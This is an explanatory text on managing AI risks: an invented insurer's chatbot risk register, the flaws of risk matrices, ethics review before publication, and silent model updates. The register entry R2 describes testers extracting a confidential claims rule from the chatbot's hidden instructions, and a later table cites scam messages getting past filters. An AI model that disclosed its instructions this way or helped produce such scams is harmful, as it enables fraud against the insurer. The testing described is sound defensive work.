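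The register should make clear that the error rate comes from a test and that the share of customers who rely on the wrong date, one quarter, is a guess. If half of them relied on it, the loss would double to $120,000. Someone who later looks at real late claims can correct the guess without redoing everything else.

NIST advises using the same time period for every risk, since a 10% chance per year is very different from a 10% chance per decade. It also recommends including secondary losses, which here would be the cost of handling complaints, possible fines and lost customers.

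NIST prefers numbers like these where the data allow, but also accepts ratings such as "low" and "high", especially for a first assessment or for effects that are hard to measure. Many organisations convert the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and multiply them to get a score.

### How scores can reverse the order

Consider two risks on five-point scales.

| | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Yearly chance | Harm if it happens | Expected yearly harm |
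|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4% | 1,000 units | 40 units |
| Risk B | 4 | 3 | 12 | 60% | 10 units | 6 units |

A manager who works through the register by score would deal with B first, even though A's expected harm is almost seven times as great.

The scores understate the differences between the two risks. A is 100 times as severe as B, but its severity score is 5 and B's is 3. B is 15 times as likely as A, and its likelihood score is four times as high. Multiplying the scores therefore gives severity far too little weight.

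If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, the insurer could add the scores instead of multiplying them. Risk A would be two steps above risk B on severity and one step below it on likelihood, so A would correctly rank first. Rounding could still put two similar risks in the wrong order.

The same problem affects *risk matrices*, grids in which each combination of likelihood and severity has a rating, often shown as a colour. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks often end up in the same cell. For example, two risks in Khlaaf's "occasional" band can differ a hundredfold in likelihood.

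Cox also showed that following a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the severe risks are rare and the mild ones common. For example, likelihood and severity might each be scored from 0 to 1, with a risk called "low" if both scores are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. A risk with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is "low", and its product is 0.14. A risk with scores of 0.6 and 0.15 is "medium", but its product is only 0.09. If the two scores for every risk on the list add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one.

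In many lists of language-model risks, the more severe harms are generally rarer, though real risks don't fit this pattern exactly. Chatbots make small mistakes every day, but people very seldom use them to try to kill thousands.

### The case for keeping the matrix

A matrix is quick to fill in, and people who can't agree on a risk's probability can often agree that it is unlikely. A matrix also works well at the extremes. If one risk is both more likely and more severe than another, a well-designed matrix will not rank it lower. For a small company with 40 candidate risks and one afternoon, a matrix may be enough to decide which ten to examine properly.

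The numbers behind an expected-harm estimate are often guesses. The insurer's "quarter of customers" came from a few people in the claims department, and multiplying it by a measured error rate does not make it more reliable. A severity score of 3 also comes from a guess, but a colleague can't tell from the score what the guess was.

It seems best to use the matrix for a first sort, with each band defined in numbers, and then rank the important risks by estimated harm. Any risk in the top severity band should get its own estimate, however unlikely it looks, because those are the risks a matrix is most likely to rank too low.

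Organisations with more data can estimate more than a single expected value. NIST shows a curve that gives the chance of losing more than any given amount in a year. In its example, a hypothetical organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more. Such a curve helps managers distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster, even when both have the same average loss.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

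Testers got the chatbot to reveal the $500 rule in 12 of 60 attempts. If each attempt has the same one-in-five chance, someone who tries ten times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But the insurer does not know how many people will try, whether they will recognise the rule as genuine, or whether they will use it.

A team that can't estimate a risk's probability can still work out how high it would have to be for a countermeasure to be worthwhile. Suppose the fraud team estimates that 200 false claims of about $450 each would follow if a rule in the chatbot's instructions became widely known, a loss of $90,000. Moving the rule into the claims software would cost $900. If this prevents the loss entirely, the expected savings in the first year exceed the cost as long as the yearly chance of the rule spreading is above 1%, so the team doesn't need to know whether that chance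 is 10% or 60%.

By the same calculation, risk A has a greater expected harm than risk B unless A's yearly chance is below 0.6%. An estimate of 4% could therefore be more than six times the true chance, and A would still rank above B.

If this doesn't settle the rating, the insurer should give a range, or write "unknown" and say who will find out more and by when. It should not enter a 3 just because 3 is the middle of the scale, since readers of the spreadsheet couldn't tell that guess from a 3 based on a month of testing.

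Outside data can narrow the range. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maintains a tracker of reported incidents and a survey of experts on which risks could cause the most severe harm. The tracker can show that something has happened before and how bad it was, but it isn't enough on its own to estimate a probability, because nobody knows how many similar chatbots ran without an incident or how many incidents went unreported.

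For severe harms with unknown probability, Derczynski and colleagues mention the precautionary principle, which means acting to prevent a harm before there is firm evidence of how likely it is. This makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible. If the insurer applied the principle to every unknown in the register, it could not launch a chatbot, and customers would go back to waiting on the phone. Waiting can also harm them, particularly if they miss deadlines.

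### Owners, countermeasures and remaining risk

NIST gives each risk an owner who is accountable for it, and allows for a separate manager who carries out the work. For the risk that the chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the head of claims makes a better owner than the engineer who maintains the chatbot. The engineer can fix the software, but the head of claims can take the chatbot offline or accept a late claim.

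The owner of a risk can *accept* it if it is already within the organization's tolerance, *mitigate* it by making it less likely or less harmful, *avoid* it by dropping whatever causes it, or *transfer* part of it to someone else, for example by buying insurance.

Transferring risk deserves some suspicion in a register for a chatbot. The insurer could put a notice under every answer telling customers not to rely on it. This might reduce the insurer's legal exposure, but it would leave customers to bear the loss. If the insurer instead promised to honour any deadline the chatbot stated, it would bear the loss itself. This would cost little, since the insurer would be paying claims it would have owed if they had arrived on time.

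The insurer decides to have the chatbot copy deadlines from the claims database instead of working them out from the policy text. Its testers ask 500 new questions and get one wrong date, a rate of 0.2%, which suggests eight wrong dates and two late claims a year. The insurer's tolerance is five late claims.

One error in 500 questions is also consistent with a true rate as high as 1.1%, which would mean about 11 late claims, so the insurer can't yet show that the chatbot is within its tolerance. If the next test used 2,500 questions and found five errors, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper limit would fall to just under five late claims.

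Countermeasures can create new risks. NIST mentions that extra login checks improve security but slow people down. For example, if an insurer connects its chatbot to its claims database, the chatbot could show a customer someone else's record, so the insurer needs to add that risk to its register.

A good warning sign appears before the damage is done. The insurer could check a sample of the chatbot's answers every month, which could reveal a rising error rate while there is still time to contact the people affected. If it instead counted customers who had lost payouts, it would discover the problem too late for those customers.

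Here are the two finished entries.

| Field | R1: wrong deadline | R2: leaked instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1 | 2 |
| Scenario | A customer with two policies asks when to file. The chatbot gives a later date from the wrong policy, and the customer files too late. | Someone extracts the rule that claims under $500 skip inspection and posts it online. People file false claims. |
| Category | Misinformation | Privacy and security |
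| Likelihood | About 20 late claims a year | Unknown. Testers extracted the rule in 12 of 60 attempts. |
| Harm to others | About $60,000 a year in lost payouts | None directly |
| Harm to the insurer | Complaints and possible fines | About $90,000 if the rule spreads |
| Countermeasure | Mitigate: copy dates from the claims database, for $15,000. Honour any date the chatbot has stated. | Avoid: move the rule into the claims software, for $900. |
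| Owner | Head of claims | Head of fraud prevention |
| Remaining risk | About 2 late claims a year, possibly 11 | People may still discover the limit by filing test claims. |
| Warning sign | Two or more wrong dates in a monthly check of 200 answers | A sudden rise in claims between $450 and $499 |
| Status | Larger test under way | Complete |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

R1 comes first partly because the insurer has not yet shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. A ranking based only on the company's own losses would probably have put R2 first.

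### Keeping the sources and the register current

A model's developer is the obvious person to update its model card, but a risk card has no obvious maintainer because nobody owns a risk such as prompt extraction. Derczynski and colleagues put their starter set of risk cards on the code-sharing site GitHub and gave up their rights to it so that anyone could improve it. They acknowledged that the set would keep developing only if enough people contributed, and that whoever controls the GitHub page keeps some power over the cards.

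The starter set's sample outputs came from models available between October 2022 and January 2023. Derczynski and colleagues left out which model produced which output because models change quickly and naming them could help attackers. As a result, a reader can't check whether the developer has since fixed the problem. An auditor should check the date of a card's last edit before relying on it, and treat an old sample prompt as a hint about what to try.

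The MIT repository has a named team, and its history is easier to follow. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 |

Version 4 appears to be the latest, so the repository is now about a year old. New material can also take a long time to be added. The December 2025 additions included a British government paper from 2023 and a 2024 report from the research organisation MITRE on 135 real incidents involving chatbots. The MITRE report would have been very useful to the insurer a year earlier.

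An organisation that cites the repository should give the version along with the number of risks, because the counts vary. The approximate numbers of risks added in each version add up to about 1,870, not 1,725, and the version 4 announcement includes both "over 1,700" risks and, further down, the previous version's total of over 1,600.

The insurer's own register is easier to maintain because every entry has an owner and a date. If the company also keeps registers for its other technology, it can combine them all to give senior managers an overall picture. Witte (2026) recommends this in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST.

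NIST suggests reviewing risks every year and archiving those that no longer matter, with evidence for each decision. It also recommends checking the archive for risks that have returned. The insurer might archive R2 once the $500 rule is out of the chatbot's instructions, but a year later a new employee could paste the rule back in to help the chatbot answer questions about small claims.

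## Assessing misuse risk before research is published

The insurer can correct its risk register whenever it learns something new, but a researcher who publishes a dataset or a model has far less control once others have copied it. It therefore matters a great deal to assess the risks beforehand. Ethics boards, funders and conferences check some research before publication, but at different stages and for different dangers.

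### Ethics boards and funders

At American universities, an institutional review board must approve research on human subjects before anyone collects data. These boards protect the people who take part. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that the US health department tells boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team pays people to argue with strangers online, the board will look at the participants' pay and consent forms, but it has no duty to ask whether scammers could learn from the transcripts. If the research involves no human subjects, many boards decline to review it at all.

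Funders could ask applicants how their research might be misused, but they usually ask about its benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that the US National Science Foundation and similar bodies want applicants to describe the impact of their work, but word their criteria around public benefit. Applicants therefore have little reason to mention harm.

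Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University. Applicants for certain AI grants submit a statement of at least a page. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain which principles should guide anyone facing those risks and how their project follows them. After the funder has chosen its preferred proposals, at least two academics from different fields read each statement. They can approve the project, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding it. The funder releases no money until the review is finished.

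Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring them to describe specific design decisions.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its comments, and eventually supported every project. Dual use came up often. Among the 35 smaller proposals, researchers raised it in ten and panellists in eight.

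The panel's demands were sometimes mild. One team wanted to build technology that detects stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers and governments might use it to monitor people. At first the team promised only to take privacy seriously. After discussions, it also agreed to explain its privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. This might influence other developers, but an employer who wants to spy on staff can leave the protections out. Another team, working on remote sensing (measuring the Earth from satellites or aircraft), argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to collect their own data. The panellists objected that this was an assumption, and that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project proceed without requiring a reply.

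Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and one of those four was considering rebuilding the project around privacy. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, and a few of the researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review. Even a review before funding can come too late, as one interviewee could not act on the panel's advice because it concerned data the team had already collected.

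The review had worked with more than 250 researchers by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter from scholars at the university. Conferences reach many more people. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received over 9,400 papers in 2020.

### Conference checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of these statements and found discussions of bias, privacy, labour and the environment, among other subjects.

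The conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist the next year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, so a paragraph on misuse left less room for experiments. The organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

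The 2026 checklist has 16 questions. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of AI patents and public interest in AI, reproduces most of the form with answers. Under "Safeguards", authors state whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add a short justification. Rafe and Das answered "N/A" because their model analyses patents and search trends and does not generate text or images. This is a good answer because readers can check the reason.

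An "N/A" without a reason is ambiguous. On the form it means that the paper poses no such risks, but NeurIPS's general guidelines also allow it when the relevant information is not available. An author could therefore use it to mean "this is safe" or "we don't know". The wording of the safeguards question also varies. On the form, the question is whether the paper describes safeguards, while in the guidelines it is whether the authors have them. An author who describes a licence that nobody will enforce can truthfully answer "yes" on the form.

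Answering "No" is not grounds for rejection either. This encourages honesty, but it leaves reviewers to object if someone releases a dangerous dataset without safeguards. Under the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers can flag a paper that may violate the conference's code of ethics, which calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

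ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language research conferences, asks authors whether they discussed the potential risks of their work. Authors who answer "no" must explain why, and those who systematically leave out explanations face rejection without review. Its guidance uses "dual use" broadly, to include harm from a system's mistakes, so the biased translations from the first section would count. The guidance states that ethics board approval does not excuse authors from discussing their work's impact on society.

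### What researchers say they do

Checklists are more useful if researchers have already thought about misuse. Between April and June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 256 who started the survey, 48 finished.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research | 77% |
| Thought about it often or always | 46% |
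| Felt positive about their institution's support | 37.5% |
| Took no steps to prevent misuse of their work | 31.8% |

The last figure can't be a share of 48 people, because 15 people would be 31.3% and 16 would be 33.3%. Kaffee and colleagues don't say what it is a share of. The other figures are imprecise too, because even in a random sample of 48, a result of 46% could easily be off by 14 percentage points.

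This sample was not random. Kaffee and colleagues advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists, and nearly all respondents lived in Europe or North America. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish it. If so, researchers in general may have done even less to prevent misuse than the respondents did. The survey also took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so habits may have changed a lot.

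The gap between 77% and 46% does not necessarily indicate complacency. Someone who thinks hard about misuse once, before choosing a project, may do more good than someone who worries about it every week. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing a task that seemed hard to misuse. Respondents did not explain how they recognised such a task.

Van Miltenburg surveyed a narrower group in October 2024, through a mailing list of 400 to 500 text generation researchers, and 23 replied. He asked open questions and did not count the answers, so his survey shows what some specialists worry about but not how many of them take precautions.

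Van Miltenburg's survey is more useful for comparing remedies. Respondents suggested compulsory model cards, ethics board reviews of research proposals, watermarks on generated text, and filters. Another suggestion was to make as much as possible open source so that others could examine it, but some respondents to the earlier survey limited access to their work to prevent misuse, and a researcher can't fully do both. One respondent said that nobody has to use AI, and van Miltenburg replied that people who avoid it can still suffer when others use it. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot can still receive a scam message written by one.

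Kaffee and colleagues also want language researchers to learn about dual use, and cite a 2013 proposal to teach life scientists about it, starting at university. But they note that such training would miss people who build language tools without a formal research education.

### Eight questions about a persuasion dataset

Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers to their survey into a checklist of eight questions, which they hoped conferences would add to their forms. Suppose a university team wants to publish Sway, an invented dataset of 30,000 online conversations. In each, a paid participant tries to change a stranger's mind about a vaccine, a local tax or a charity. The team recorded the stranger's age, the arguments used and how far the stranger's opinion moved. It hopes health services will use Sway to write more convincing leaflets.

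| Question, in short | Answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Did you state the intended use? | Yes | Scammers can ignore it. |
| C2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes | A government could train software to find persuasive critics, but public forum posts would serve almost as well. |
| C3. Does it have a military application? | Yes | An army could write better propaganda, or better safety notices for its own soldiers. |
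| C4. Could anyone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups? | Yes | The age labels reveal which arguments work best on people over 70. |
| C5. Could anyone use it to manipulate people? | Yes | The team has not measured how much more persuasive Sway would make a model. |
| C6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Yes | The team had one short phone call with a lawyer. |
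| C7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | No | Two members took a good course at another university. |
| C8. Did your ethics board review the dataset for dual use and approve it? | No | The board approved the payments and consent forms but did not consider misuse. |

C2 to C5 are problematic because all four original questions use the word "can". With enough imagination, a researcher could answer "yes" to most of them even for a spelling checker. A careless team might answer "no" to all four and appear to have made something safer than an honest team that used the same dataset and answered "yes" each time.

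C8 combines two questions. The board approved the study, so a hurried author could easily answer "yes", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the board had considered misuse.

The checklist also lacks a question about crime. Kaffee and colleagues left it out because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions would cover it. But fraud is probably the most likely misuse of Sway, and the examples in C5 are spreading disinformation and polarising people, so the team might answer C5 with elections in mind and never think about scams.

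A better answer to C5 would include a test. Suppose the team trains a small model on Sway and shows its messages to volunteers, whose opinions move by an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale. Without this training, the same model moves opinions by 4 points. The team then removes the age labels and trains the model again, and this time opinions move by 4.5 points. The team could publish Sway without the age labels and let researchers apply for the full version.

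The yes-or-no answer to C5 is the same for both versions, even though removing the ages cuts the added persuasive power by three-quarters. Removing them also eliminates much of the benefit for health services, which wanted to write better leaflets for older patients. The team can weigh that loss against the danger only if it has measured both.

### Recognising a danger without acting on it

Research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks is a hard test for ethics statements because its potential for misuse is obvious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews papers that present such agents, and its 2026 revision covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026.

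They found that 57% of the papers recognised dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Counting general security advice as a countermeasure raises that share to about a third. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers kept their own experiments under control.

The 15% includes only papers that describe their countermeasures. Some authors may have withheld their code for safety without saying so. When Happe and Cito assumed that all unreleased code was withheld for safety, and also counted general advice, the share with countermeasures rose to 70%. The true figure is probably between the two, but readers can't tell which authors took precautions.

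Most of these papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences introduced for 2026. Two of the six conferences that Happe and Cito compared now require a separate ethics section, and all six can reject papers that violate their ethics rules. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list either their countermeasures or the risks they left unaddressed. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by discussing harms without preventing any.

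Pressure from reviewers does not seem to change much research either. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. They found 446 papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each by hand.

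| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changes in wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changes to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and noticed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The next reviewers may never learn of them. NeurIPS, for example, tells its reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, because doing so could reveal who wrote the paper.

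Some papers went unchanged for reasons other than neglect. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in six of the 25 cases the authors already had relevant practices in place. The flags covered fairness and research conduct as well as misuse. The study also could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the largest change.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then review the matter afresh. This seems fair to authors whose work was flagged by mistake, because they could explain, and it would give authors less reason to make empty concessions.

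### Objections to checklists

Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge Widder and Nafus's criticism that checklists shift responsibility away from the people who create software. An author can tick a box about misuse and leave the rest to the ethics board, which may assume the conference will deal with it. Kaffee and colleagues reply that they tried to take this criticism into account, and that a checklist should only start a conversation among people new to the subject.

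Their last three questions are about help from institutions. If hundreds of authors from one university reported that they had received no training on misuse, the university might feel obliged to provide some. But an individual author could use the same answer as an excuse.

Another complaint is that checklists produce boilerplate. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist is long and tedious, makes ethics look like bureaucracy and does not reach readers. The point about readers is weaker under the 2026 rules, which require authors to publish the final checklist with the paper. But the checklist comes after the references and appendices, where few people will look for a warning.

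Beygelzimer and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wanted the checklist to take little effort, and they put it in the paper template so that authors would see it early. Kaffee and colleagues defend short lists by noting that in medicine, simple checklists have worked best at reducing human error. The comparison is limited because nobody can check whether a dataset "can" harm a marginalised group in the way a nurse can check whether the right patient is on the operating table.

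The review of music papers recommends requiring an extra page for ethics, providing good examples from previous years, and making the statement due a week before the paper. The earlier deadline is sensible, but authors may copy the examples, as people did with finished data cards. Researchers who went through the Stanford review also asked for examples and more specific prompts, though one warned that statements might become "template-y". However, the Stanford panel reads each statement and can ask for a better one.

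Happe and Cito suggest that conferences ask authors which steps they took to prevent harm and how much remaining harm they accept. This would take conferences very little effort. Sway could still answer vaguely, but a reviewer would more easily notice that it had not named a step.

### Checks after publication

Few of these procedures require anyone to look at the research again once it is public.

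| Procedure | When it happens | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before data collection | Approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years, and researchers must report changes to the study |
| Ethics and Society Review | Before the funder releases money | Yearly, through the grant report |
| NeurIPS checklist and ethics review | When authors submit a paper | Possible at any time, but not required |
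| ACL Rolling Review checklist | When authors submit a paper | None in the checklist |
| Kaffee and colleagues' checklist | When choosing a project and before publication | None |

The Ethics and Society Review comes closest to requiring researchers to look back at their work, but its yearly check is part of grant reporting. If Sway's dataset came out in the last month of the project's funding, the final report would be due before scammers had much time to use the data. An ethics board might renew its approval after that, but it would still be checking how participants are treated.

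NeurIPS can investigate a paper after publication and revoke its published status, but the investigation is about whether the authors followed the code of ethics. If they described reasonable safeguards and a gang got around them, they may have broken no rule, and the conference would have no particular reason to record the misuse.

Kaffee and colleagues intended their checklist to help with the later stages of research, but its eight questions don't cover who will watch for misuse, for how long, or what they will do if they find it. The NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review checklists both mention monitoring for misuse as a countermeasure that authors could discuss. Sway's authors could promise to search for harmful uses every six months for two years, but a dataset's later uses are difficult to trace, and neither checklist provides for anyone to check that the searches happen.

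## Updating the documents when the model changes

The insurer's testers asked the claims chatbot 500 questions about deadlines and got one wrong date. That result describes Lantern 1.2 with the filters and hidden instructions in place during the test. If Lantern's developer changes the filters next month, the chatbot may make more or fewer mistakes, but the insurer's risk register will still show one error in 500. Lantern's model card will also be out of date, although the product keeps the same name.

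*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves but isn't publicly disclosed. An update isn't silent if the company documents it, gives the model a new version number or publishes new test results.

### How a model changes under the same name

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change much more than the *weights*, the parameters the model learned in training. Each kind of change could make a different part of Lantern's documents wrong.

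| What changes | How it happens | What could go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model a little more, perhaps to make it politer. | Every test result in the model card |
| Numerical precision | The developer stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed to about a quarter and slightly alters the answers. | Scores close to a threshold |
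| Hidden instructions | Staff rewrite the system prompt. | The 42% refusal rate for fraud requests that come with a plausible lie |
| Filters | Staff adjust which messages the app blocks. | The 18 scam messages that got through out of 200 |
| Routing | Software starts sending easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model. | The assumption that all the results describe one model |
| Tools | Staff connect a search engine. | The benefit of removing weapons documents from the training data, since the model can now look them up |

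Many of these changes make a product safer. If a developer learns that people have found a way around its fraud filter, it should fix the filter before it revises the model card. But it should still revise the card, because people will otherwise keep using the old figures to make decisions.

A model can change while its product name stays the same. Software developers often call a model by an *alias*, such as "gpt-5", which the model's provider can point at a different model at any time. A snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", is supposed to stay fixed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a company that tested it at the start and end of that period would have tested two different models.

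The same name can refer to different products on the same day. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, discloses that it serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at a precision of about 4 bits, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, so a reader who checked only with Anthropic would have thought the model was no longer available.

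### What outsiders can find out

Abraham and Bucknall asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety test to the model that customers receive. They examined nine developers that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

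For each developer, the researchers answered 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. They answered four separate questions for each host. They used only public documents and ordinary access to each company's API, the interface through which customers' software calls a model.

One person did all the scoring and recorded the source, date and exact wording behind each score, in more than 270 rows of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This probably caught some mistakes, but the co-author did not score the companies independently, so the study can't show how often two raters would disagree.

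The developers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored the most (23) and Meta the fewest (8), partly because Meta's service had a waiting list during some of the study and the researchers couldn't inspect it fully. Small differences in rank mean little. For example, Cohere came second with 22 points but scored slightly higher than OpenAI as a percentage of the points available, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

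The individual answers are more useful than the totals.

| What an outsider could find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in how existing models behave | 3 of 9 |
| Changes relevant to safety, in the change log | 2 of 9 |
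| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the developer tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that customers receive the tested snapshot | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |

(One sentence in the paper puts the number of developers that document changes in behaviour at four, but the score beside it is three.)

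Most developers tell customers about launches and prices, but few tell them when an existing model starts refusing fewer requests. Among the hosts, only Together AI disclosed numerical precision.

These results don't show how often silent updates happen. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, and they warn that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. DeepSeek's ten releases, for example, are known because DeepSeek listed them. The researchers gathered much of their evidence in May 2026, and developers may have improved their documents since.

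### Connecting a test to the model that customers use

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is detailed, but it does not link its safety scores to a specific snapshot of the model. The forty-page card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", neither of which is a snapshot name. Customers can call the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" through the API, but the card lacks the one line needed to state whether that snapshot produced the scores.

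Abraham and Bucknall also criticise OpenAI and the other eight developers for having usage policies that cover a whole service instead of a particular model snapshot. This complaint seems weaker, because a ban on fraud should apply to every model, and a reader who wants to know which rules were in force during a test mainly needs the date of the policy.

Anthropic was the only developer to name the snapshot it had tested. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic stated that it had evaluated the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same problem. Reporting the highest score is sensible, but Anthropic should name the snapshot next to each score.

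Customers have to trust the company about which version of a model they are using. The API may return the name of a snapshot, but the company chooses which name it returns. Customers cannot inspect the weights, hidden instructions or filters. Setting the model's temperature to zero does not help much, since the company could still replace the snapshot between tests.

Replicate partly solves this problem by identifying each deployed model by a hash, which works like the checksum of a dataset, and keeping old versions available. A tester can record the hash in a report, and a reader can later call the version with that hash and know it is the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could connect their tests to their products and have chosen not to.

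They are right that it is possible, though it would take more work for a large chatbot, because the developer would also need to hash the filters, hidden instructions and routing, which may sit outside the model's files and change separately. Customers would also still rely on Replicate to run the files it claims to run. But a company could no longer mislead customers just by staying quiet, because it would have to publish a false hash to do so.

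Outsiders could test the models for changes, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that may discourage this. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, and the other five prohibit certain competitive uses, which could be read to include benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbour*, which would protect people from these clauses when they test models in good faith for research, audits or public oversight.

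The insurer is unlikely to count as a competitor, and its own checks are simple. It should call a snapshot instead of an alias, record the snapshot's retirement date, and save the model name and any version code the API returns alongside each test result. Its register already includes a monthly check of 200 answers, in which two or more wrong dates are a warning sign. If a silent update pushed the error rate from 0.2% back up to 2%, the check would have about a 91% chance of catching it in the first month. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about one month in sixteen.

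### Deciding which changes need a new document

A developer can't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial after every small change, such as correcting a typo in the system prompt. Laws and codes usually require action only after a "material" or "substantial" change, but they seldom specify how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer does |
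|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous capability that the model did not have before | Repeats the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updates the documentation |
| Component | A change to the hidden instructions, filters, routing, tools, search system or computing limits | Logs the change within a fixed period |

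Here is how a year of changes to Lantern's app might look under this system.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Trigger | What the developer found and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | New filter for messages that combine a bank's name with a link | Component | 18 convincing scam messages from 200 requests. Updated the card. |
| 2 July | New hidden instructions, so that Lantern refuses fewer ordinary work requests | Component and capability | 36 scam messages from 200 new requests. Repeated the safety evaluation and restored the old instructions on 9 July. |
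| 20 September | Precision cut from 16 bits to 4 | None | No test crossed a threshold, so the developer did not have to report the change. |

The July entry shows why it helps to log components. Whoever rewrote the instructions wanted Lantern to be more useful to office workers and may not have thought about fraud. Because the change had to go in the log, somebody had a reason to rerun the fraud test.

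The September entry shows that numerical precision is missing from the list of components. This looks like an oversight, since Abraham and Bucknall criticise hosts for not disclosing it. Developers would need to write one more line per change to include it.

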